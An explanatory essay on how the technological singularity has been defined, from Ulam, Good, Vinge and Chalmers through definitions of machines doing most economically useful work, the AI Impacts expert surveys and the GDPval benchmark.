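# Defining the technological singularity: milestones, capability thresholds and self-directed learning

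## What does "the technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point at which technology, usually machine intelligence, changes human life so much that past experience is no longer a guide to it. Mathematicians and statisticians developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it its present name in 1983. Writers have never agreed on what has to happen. Some define it as an event, such as machines becoming able to do most paid work. Others define it as a level of machine ability, or as a process in which machines improve machines at a growing rate. Several technology executives announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun, but nobody can check such a claim without knowing which meaning the speaker had in mind.

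Discussions of the singularity often use two related terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI with roughly human breadth of ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. Definitions differ on how well it must perform, on which tasks, and how independently. Superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An AGI could in principle stay at the human level permanently, and much of the debate about the singularity is over whether it would.

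### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. The earliest known use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

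That single sentence is weak support for all the claims later writers have based on it. Ulam gave no date for the conversation. He quoted von Neumann directly in the previous sentence but only summarised him in this one, so the phrase may be Ulam's own. In a letter of 30 December 1957 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his draft as "written in haste" to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes. The remark does not mention intelligent machines, and von Neumann's published worries were also about other things. In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can we survive technology*, he argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had reached an absolute limit in safety, because the world was running short of the geographical and political room that ever larger technologies need.

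### Good's argument

Machine intelligence entered the discussion separately. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traced the idea to Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to a first sketch by the British statistician I. J. Good in 1959. Good's full statement grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note on the text, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*.

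Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

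Good's definition covers *all* intellectual activities, and deciding what to study and then learning it is surely one of them. So although the definition sets no separate condition on how the machine learns, a machine that could learn only what its makers gave it would not qualify, however well it performed elsewhere. Whether less capable systems also need to direct their own learning is an open question.

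In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later laid out the reasoning in numbered premises, which makes it easier to see where it could fail. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He claimed that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades more. All three claims assume there are no "defeaters", his term for a disaster, a loss of interest, or a deliberate decision to stop.

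The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can keep improving, such as a learning algorithm, a better version of it should soon produce a more intelligent system. Improving a software copy of a human brain would only make the copy more accurate, so brain emulation would not by itself lead past the human level. Chalmers thought emulation would still speed up the search for other methods.

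The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations, and Chalmers used a hundredfold gain as an example of superintelligence. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is his example of diminishing returns, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. There is then no intelligence explosion, even though each generation still designs a more intelligent one.

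The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if greater intelligence does not make a system a better designer. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. An explosion does not follow from his definition of the machine alone, and whether one would occur is an empirical question.

### Vinge's essay

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote fiction, first applied the word "singularity" to the argument in a 1983 opinion article. The term spread through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence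 arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had earlier thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent
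- biological improvement of the human intellect itself.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and its steady improvement was the main reason for Vinge's confidence. Only the first is an AI project in the usual sense. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely the easier route to superhuman intelligence, and said that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. In his account, the superhuman system that brings about the singularity could therefore include human beings.

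Later definitions mostly leave out the idea of machines waking up. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) pointed out that a machine could reshape the world according to its preferences without being conscious, and Chalmers defined intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of his argument. This makes the idea easier to test, since an examiner can observe what a system does.

Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought superhuman intelligence would bring forecasting to a point "where our models must be discarded". He compared this change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can run through the possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still would be as different from people as people are from other animals. He said science fiction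 writers noticed the problem early because their job was to write specific stories about the future, and they repeatedly found that they could not see past this point.

Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress. Vinge also did not think that greater speed alone would change very much. He called a human-level mind running faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

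In the essay, Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until it caused true technological unemployment, which he listed among the symptoms of an approaching singularity. A later writer who defines the singularity as the point at which machines can do most economically useful work is treating one of Vinge's symptoms as the singularity itself. Vinge also expected that if the singularity was not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep it rising.

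Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation leaves out this condition. Vinge disagreed with Good, replying that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits or robins.

### Three ideas under one word

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, sorted them into three schools in his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, "Three Major Singularity Schools". He gave each school a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

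| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will differ in kind from the present | Nobody can predict anything about a world with smarter minds in it | Vernor Vinge |
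| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He gave the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. The event horizon school must object that the forecaster is trying to predict what a smarter-than-human mind will do. The intelligence explosion school must object that progress will depart from the old curve once the designers themselves run at the speed of transistors. Kurzweil, an inventor who dates the singularity to 2045, draws roughly this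 kind of curve.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature. He found that the three main groupings matched Yudkowsky's. He also listed other uses, including any technology that speeds up the making of better technology, a change to a new form of organisation comparable to the step from single cells to animals, and a crisis caused by growing complexity.

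One of the nine is nearly the reverse of the popular idea. Some writers place the singularity at the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where progress is fastest and begins to slow. By that standard, it may be well in the past. D. J. LePoire fitted such a curve to the history of physics and found its midpoint in 1925. Yudkowsky criticized this usage because it names a point on a graph without explaining why that point matters.

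Few if any people expect progress to become infinite at a finite date, although that is what the word "singularity" most naturally suggests. Sandberg complained that the name had led people to assume that every version of the idea involved such an infinity, and so to dismiss them all as physically impossible. Equations in some growth models do reach infinity, but this usually means that the model no longer applies at that point.

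### Which ideas imply which

Any one of these three ideas could easily be true without the others, but Vinge held all three, and many people since have taken evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

Change can accelerate without machine intelligence. In one of the models Sandberg reviewed, economic growth speeds up because larger populations contain more inventors. That kind of acceleration could continue for centuries without producing a mind better than a human one.

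Machines could also overtake people and eventually become superintelligent without an intelligence explosion. Sandberg called this a linear takeover, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. To use invented numbers, if the human level is 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, they draw level in year 45 and then pull ahead, still progressing at the same rate as in year 1. The crossing may still feel sudden, because people are much better at noticing differences in ability near their own level than far below it.

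The link is tighter in the other direction. An intelligence explosion that runs far enough ends in superintelligence by definition, and it should also speed up technology to the extent that technology depends on intelligence. That condition matters because, as Chalmers showed, the argument for an explosion requires only some capacity that can be used to increase itself, not a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability is an example, since better programmers write better programming systems. Other capacities rise only to the extent that they correlate with the self-improving one. An explosion in programming ability might also improve scientific reasoning but do much less for the ability to run a nursery or lay bricks.

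Chalmers treated an explosion in speed as logically independent of the explosion in intelligence. In a speed explosion, AI systems design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner, without necessarily becoming more intelligent. Chalmers used "singularity" only for Good's recursive mechanism, with or without a gain in speed.

The limit to prediction is the loosest fit of the three. Prediction can fail without any superhuman mind. Sandberg described a model of prices and supply, due to Hamacher, in which small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially until forecasts become worthless. Superhuman minds also may not make prediction fail completely. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody can foresee without playing at its level. But a weak player facing Deep Blue could have predicted who would win, which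 is the most important fact about the game. A superintelligence with known goals might be partly predictable in the same way. The core claim survives this objection, but I think most readers would agree that the strong claim does not.

The differences between these definitions affect what counts as evidence. Charts of computing power, patents or economic output can support or undermine a claim about accelerating change. Sandberg judged that such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction, since both concern something that has not happened yet and need not follow from the existing trend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats explosive progress in every scientific field as an expected result of a superintelligence's research, not as part of the definition of superintelligence.

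### Milestone, capability threshold, process

Sandberg also noticed confusion over whether the singularity is a point in time, a process or a long historical trend. Three forms of definition help distinguish these.

A milestone definition specifies a datable event that either has or has not happened. The most important milestone here is the work milestone, the point at which machines can perform most economically useful human work. Checking whether this milestone has been reached requires looking across the whole economy, and many different machines may share the work.

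A capability threshold is a level of ability that a system either reaches or doesn't, regardless of how anyone uses it. AGI, superintelligence and Good's ultraintelligent machine are all thresholds. Examining a system shows whether it has reached a threshold, so a system that sits unused in a laboratory can qualify. People easily mistake thresholds for milestones because a system first reaches a threshold on a particular date.

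A process definition describes the singularity as a pattern of change over time, such as self-reinforcing improvement or accelerating growth. Examples include Good's intelligence explosion and the version of it now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, which does the same in turn, with little or no human help. Confirming such a process takes a series of observations long enough to show that the gains persist or grow.

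Vinge's essay describes a threshold (superhuman intelligence), a process (the runaway change that follows) and an event (the end of the human era). His limit to prediction fits none of these forms well, because it depends on what forecasters can know and would move with a better forecaster.

### One timeline, three dates

A hypothetical timeline shows how far the forms can diverge. In year 5, an AI system passes a broad test of general ability at the level of a capable adult. In year 8, its successors take over AI research, designing, training and checking new systems without human researchers. In year 12, machines can do most paid work, including physical jobs that required better robots.

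People can agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about when the singularity happens, because they define it differently. Someone who defines it as human-level general ability dates it to year 5. Someone who defines it as AI improving AI dates it to year 8 at the earliest, and someone who defines it by work dates it to year 12. In year 10, the first would say it happened five years ago, the second that it has been under way for two years, and the third that it has not happened yet.

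Nothing fixes the order, either. The table gives the same three developments in two other invented histories.

| Invented history | General test passed (threshold) | AI research automated (process begins) | Most paid work possible (milestone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 12 |
| Research first | Year 9 | Year 4 | Year 12 |
| Work first | Year 14 | Never | Year 10 |

In the "research first" history, the system is excellent at writing code and running experiments on computers, but poor at much else that the general test covers. Those skills are enough to automate AI research, and the improved systems pass the test five years later. Chalmers allowed that a system well below the human level overall could start this process if it could improve itself or design better successors, although he was not sure that any such system would exist.

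In the "work first" history, companies build thousands of specialised machines for jobs such as warehouse work, bookkeeping and routine diagnosis. Together, these machines can do most paid work by year 10, but no single machine has general ability until year 14. People continue to direct AI research because choosing which problems to pursue is never automated.

Each date is also less certain than it looks in the table. The test in year 5 is set at the human level, so a follower of Good or Vinge would reject it and wait for a machine that far surpasses everyone, which might come in year 11 or never. Progress may also slow after year 8. If each generation of automated research yields half the gain of the one before, there will be no intelligence explosion even though machines have replaced human researchers. The year 12 date is uncertain because machines may be able to do a job for years before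 anyone gives it to them.

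## What would it be for machines to do most economically useful work?

The work milestone looks easier to check than a claim about intelligence, because governments already count jobs and wages. But researchers and companies have worded it in at least five ways since 2005. In a 2023 survey, the dates AI researchers forecast for two of these wordings were 69 years apart.

### Five wordings

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). He gave 22 job titles as examples from a list called America's Job Bank, including financial examiner, paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. Close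 to half require physical work or presence.

Nilsson also suggested measuring progress towards a pass by the fraction of these jobs that machines could "acceptably" perform. That is a fairly low standard, since employers accept a lot of ordinary work. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and replied that humans do all of them. Humans collectively do, but no one person could do all 22, because some require years of training. The test therefore compares machines with a workforce, and a different program could do each job.

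*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranked Nilsson's employment test as more demanding than two others. In the coffee test, a robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. In the robot college student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. Foresight Institute pointed out that housekeeping, one of the jobs in Nilsson's test, already includes the coffee test. The student test is harder to compare because the robot has to learn during the test. An employer applying Nilsson's test would see only the finished work, so a machine that engineers had trained separately for each job could pass. Nilsson's lecture slides list the employment test beside the Turing test under the question of how we would know that a computer was intelligent. He meant it as evidence of intelligence, and the economic forecasts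 came later.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom chose a looser wording when they surveyed experts about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes HLMI as machines able to handle "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession. Taken literally, the wording sets a very low standard for skilled professions, since a typical human cannot perform surgery at all.

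The best-known wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the definition that April. OpenAI also promised that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping, typically once the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to this promise would first have to agree with the company on what the definition means.

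OpenAI has not kept to one definition of AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a capability threshold and does not mention work. When the company's chief executive restated its principles in April 2026, he kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but did not define AGI (Altman, *Our principles*, 2026). heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the new text as less concerned with AGI than the Charter was.

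The remaining two wordings come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. It also uses the name HLMI, but for a much stricter condition, in which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey's other question was about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, the researchers told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

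| Wording | How much work | How well | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (2005) | The jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptably | Not stated |
| HLMI, "most professions" version | Most professions | At least as well as a typical human | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not stated |
| HLMI, "every task" version | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
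| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |

Using one name for two definitions has caused mistakes. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their text, at one point apply the "most human professions" wording to dates that AI Impacts collected by asking the stricter question about every task.

### Autonomy, standard and cost

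The Charter's definition is the most quoted, and nearly every word in it has more than one reasonable reading. "Highly autonomous" could describe a machine that finishes a job without step-by-step instructions, one that works for months unchecked, or one that chooses its own goals. A lawyer might get through the work of ten lawyers by signing off the output of ten legal programs. On the first reading, autonomous machines do nearly all the legal work in that office, but on the second they do none of it, because the lawyer checks their output.

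The phrase "unaided machines" in the AI Impacts questions suggests the stricter reading. Sarma and colleagues' definition of AGI suggests the looser one. They call their definition similar to the Charter's, but they emphasise measurable performance on tasks and treat the independent pursuit of goals as a different definition. The lawyer's programs might well qualify by their standard.

A machine can be autonomous in its work without being autonomous in its learning. A delivery robot could run for a year without supervision, using only skills that engineers gave it beforehand. It would count as "highly autonomous" on any reading that concerns only the work. The difference would matter if the job changed and the robot needed a new skill.

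The phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans. A program that translates better than 60% of professional translators would outperform a typical professional but not the best ones, and it would have outperformed the typical member of the public for years. A company that wants to announce AGI early has a reason to compare its system with less skilled people.

The Charter's wording also leaves out cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proofreading system and a care robot both do better work than people, but the system costs 300 where a proofreader costs 100, and the robot costs 640 where a carer costs 40. Neither machine satisfies the AI Impacts definitions, because neither is cheaper than the person. If the cost of machines halves every year, the proofreading system becomes cheaper than the proofreader in two years, at 75. The robot takes five years, because after four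 it costs exactly as much as the carer. A cost condition therefore tends to delay the automation of low-paid work the longest, even where machines can already do the work better.

### Most of what?

"Most" presumably means more than half, but whether machines pass that threshold can depend on whether we count jobs or wages. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 35 do desk work for a weekly wage of 100 and 65 do manual or care work for 40. If machines could do all the desk work as well as people but none of the other work, they would cover 35% of jobs. They would also cover 57% of wages, because the desk workers earn 3,500 of the total weekly wage bill of 6,100.

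Measuring by hours or by occupations gives different results again. Suppose the desk workers work 40 hours a week and the others 30, and the desk workers belong to 30 occupations and the others to 20.

| What is counted | Desk work | Manual and care work | Share that machines cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 35 | 65 | 35% |
| Hours a week | 1,400 | 1,950 | 42% |
| Weekly wages | 3,500 | 2,600 | 57% |
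| Occupations | 30 | 20 | 60% |

Wages probably fit the Charter's phrase best, since "economically valuable" suggests giving more weight to work that earns more. But wages change once machines arrive. If employers adopt the new machines and the pay for desk work falls from 100 to 30, desk work makes up only 1,050 of a wage bill of 3,650, or 29%. Measured at current wages, the machines' share has dropped back below half because they lowered the pay for desk work, even though they can still do all of it. A definition based on wages therefore needs a fixed base year, as a price index does.

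Most real jobs also mix tasks that machines can do with tasks they can't. If machines can do 60% of the tasks in each of the 100 jobs, they can do 60% of all tasks but no whole job. If all the tasks take equal time, an employer could reorganise the work so that 40 people do the remaining tasks, but until that happens, a count of jobs shows no automation.

In the invented economy, the share of work that machines do depends on whether physical work counts. If only desk work counted, they would already have reached 100%. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, and Nilsson plainly meant to include it, but other definitions of AGI leave it out. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) contrast the coffee test, which a machine without a body cannot attempt, with a Google DeepMind framework that excludes physical tasks without explaining why. They consider the exclusion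 odd, because physical tasks are no harder to specify than mental ones.

The list of jobs also needs a date. In 1800, most people worked on the land, and in rich countries machines now do most of that work. If the list contains the jobs of 1800, those countries might have passed the milestone long ago, except that a tractor with a driver is not highly autonomous. If it contains only the jobs that people still hold, machines may never reach half of it, because every job they take over drops off the list.

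A third possibility is to count whatever work exists at the time, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. This is the only version in which learning is hard to avoid. Either people retrain the machines for each new job, in which case the machines keep doing most of the work only as long as that human effort continues, or the machines learn the new jobs themselves.

### Able to do the work, or doing it

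Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when companies put it into wide use, and when its effects on productivity or employment become measurable. They note that when American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may spread faster, because companies can distribute software over the internet almost instantly, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

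In its surveys, AI Impacts asked whether it would be feasible for machines to do the work. In OpenAI's Charter, "outperform" could refer to either good test results or a record of real employment. Test results are available sooner, and researchers have since built tests from samples of paid work, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can always establish broad real-world ability. Actual use is stronger evidence that a machine can do a job, but lack of use is much weaker evidence that it can't, because licensing laws or customers' preferences can keep people in jobs that machines could do.

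People could keep working even after machines became better than them at everything. Foresight Institute based this claim on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties gain from trade whenever their relative skills differ. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 reports or cook 10 meals, and a person can write one report or cook four meals. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to cook a meal it could write two reports, whereas the person could write only a quarter of a report in the time they take to cook one. As long as machine time is scarce, the machine should write and the person should cook.

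The law does not guarantee that the cook earns enough to live on. The same article quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who described a common view among technologists that machines will do almost all jobs for less than human subsistence wages. The example also satisfies the Charter's wording but not the AI Impacts definition of HLMI. The machine outperforms people at all of the work, but its time is so valuable that its meals cost more than the person's, so it does not do every task "more cheaply". Vinge listed technological unemployment among the symptoms of an approaching singularity, but the Charter's milestone could be reached without it.

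### What AI researchers forecast

The AI Impacts surveys are the largest attempt to estimate when machines will reach this milestone by asking experts. AI Impacts ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents for the first three rounds. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year at six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. They gave most questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short. The HLMI question received 1,714 answers and the question on full automation 774.

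Half the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years would pass before the milestone became that likely. The other half saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gave that person's probability for every other year. They then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

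This date is the year by which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%. Reports often call it a median, as Sarma and colleagues do, but it is not the middle respondent's answer. If one researcher gives an 80% chance by 2047 and another gives 20%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even.

| Survey | HLMI (every task) | Full automation (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
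| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article about survey results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it sampled. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. The 2042 date is therefore best read as the opinion of publishing researchers at the end of 2024, and those who have seen the systems of 2026 may well think differently.

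### Why the two questions give such different dates

Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising because an occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asked whether respondents really expected people to have AI that was better at everything and then "effectively sit on that for several generations" while the AI did AI research.

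The two forecasts are much closer at the early end. In the 2023 answers, the average probability reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% level.

Grace and colleagues offered several possible explanations without choosing between them. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who feared a war or a ban on AI research could have given later dates for full automation. That may explain some of the gap, but respondents would have to expect a lot of disruption for it to explain all 69 years.

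The order of the questions could matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured the jobs that are hardest to automate may well give a later date than people who have only read the words "every task".

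Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The occupations they named as the last to become automatable give this explanation little support. The largest groups of answers were computer and mathematical work (91), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Healthcare involves a lot of manual work, but none of the five groups consists mainly of it.

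The last explanation is that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and gave the year when employers would have automated every occupation. This is easy to believe because Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake when they wrote that the full-automation date requires economic deployment as well as capability.

Forecasts for single tasks in the same survey suggest that respondents gave later dates for full automation because they were thinking about whole occupations. Of the 39 tasks in the survey, solving long-standing problems in mathematics had the longest forecast, at 27 years, and the forecast for wiring a new house was 17 years. These forecasts are close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. The 39 tasks cannot represent all human work, but none of them looks hard enough to delay the automation of an occupation until 2116.

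There may be a real difference between holding a job and completing a list of tasks. Holding a job includes noticing what needs doing, deciding what to do first, answering for mistakes and improving with years of experience, all of which a list of tasks can easily leave out. Respondents who thought about occupations this way were judging a more independent kind of machine, perhaps one that learns on the job. This is a guess, because the survey did not test it.

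Some of the gap probably comes from instability in the answers. Even for HLMI alone, with an identical definition, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for dates reached 50% after 17 years, while those who were given dates and asked for probabilities reached it after 34. Many researchers probably have no settled forecast for when machines will overtake human workers, and partly construct one from the wording of the question.

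AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that writers had reported the HLMI figures, which give the earlier date, far more widely than those for full automation. The survey team's own announcement, *2022 AI expert survey results*, acknowledged that its headline figure "biasedly" left out the second question. The reanalysis therefore combined the answers to both questions into one estimate, to leave less room for selective quotation. This is fairer than quoting 2047 alone, but a combined date hides how much the answers to the two questions differed.

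Both questions concern every task or occupation, whereas the Charter's milestone concerns only most work. Machines must be able to do half of all work before they can do all of it, so if the 2042 forecast for HLMI is right, they will reach the Charter's milestone earlier, possibly much earlier. Even the 2098 forecast is compatible with machines being able to do most work by 2050, with a few occupations taking another half-century.

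### Is paid work the right thing to count?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the phrase "economically valuable" itself. They argue that defining AGI by economic value assumes other kinds of work are worth less, which is a value judgement. They regard intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health", so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having. They criticize companies and researchers for presenting these choices as technical decisions when people with different values could reasonably choose otherwise, though they consider such choices unavoidable and don't think making them is wrong.

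Unpaid work shows how much the choice of measure matters. A father who looks after his own children adds nothing to a count of jobs or wages. If he and a neighbour pay each other to look after one another's children, the economy gains two jobs and two wages, although the children receive no more care. If the invented economy of 100 workers also had 50 full-time unpaid carers, machines that match the 35 desk workers would cover 23% of the people working instead of 35%, but still 57% of wages. A machine that could do all of the unpaid care would not change the wage figure. Counting by wages also makes one desk worker count as much as two and a half paid carers.

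The usual reply is that markets at least supply a public measure. Wages result from very many decisions by employers and workers, so no panel has to decide what each kind of work is worth. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, took this idea furthest with a test in which an AI system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023), he argued that a test should measure what a system can do in the world as well as how it appears, and asked what could be more telling than making money.

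A bank balance is a poor guide to how much work a machine can do, though it is easier to check than a judgement about intelligence. A trading program could pass a test based on its bank balance through skill in a single market, luck or fraud, and still be unable to do any of the 22 jobs on Nilsson's list. Wage statistics cover far more kinds of work and are less open to that problem, but wages also reflect bargaining power and the number of people willing to do the job.

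National statistical offices also publish figures on unpaid work, using surveys that record the hours people spend on cooking, cleaning and care. A count of all working hours, paid and unpaid, would be about as easy to check as a count of wages, and it would include unpaid carers. It would also treat an hour of childcare as equal to an hour of accountancy, which is a value judgement too.

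## How much of that work can machines do now?

In one test of paid work, experts judged AI output at least as good as a professional's in 74% of comparisons. In another, the best system reached that standard on 41% of projects. Both tests contain only work that one person can finish alone at a computer, so neither figure is the share of the economy's work that machines can do.

### Two tests of paid work

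OpenAI published the first test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in autumn 2025. *GDPval* covers the occupations with the largest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, limited to occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. These 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished version, which took seven hours on average.

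Other experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with the professional's, side by side and without labels, and say which is better or call a tie. The main results cover 220 of the tasks. Removing the labels did not always hide who had done the work, because the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two human judges agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

A GDPval score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6%. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

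That 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties, so the judges preferred the AI's work more than twice as often as the professional's. With the same share of ties, a second professional of equal skill would win 43% of comparisons and lose 43%, for a score of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore scored well above the professionals' level on these particular tasks.

Newer models would probably score higher, but the best-known later results no longer compare them with people. The firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, with an AI model as the judge. The news site Infobae reported that in September 2026 the firm changed the anchor for its scale from a human professional to an AI model. Its scores now rank AI systems against each other but don't measure how often the leading system matches a person.

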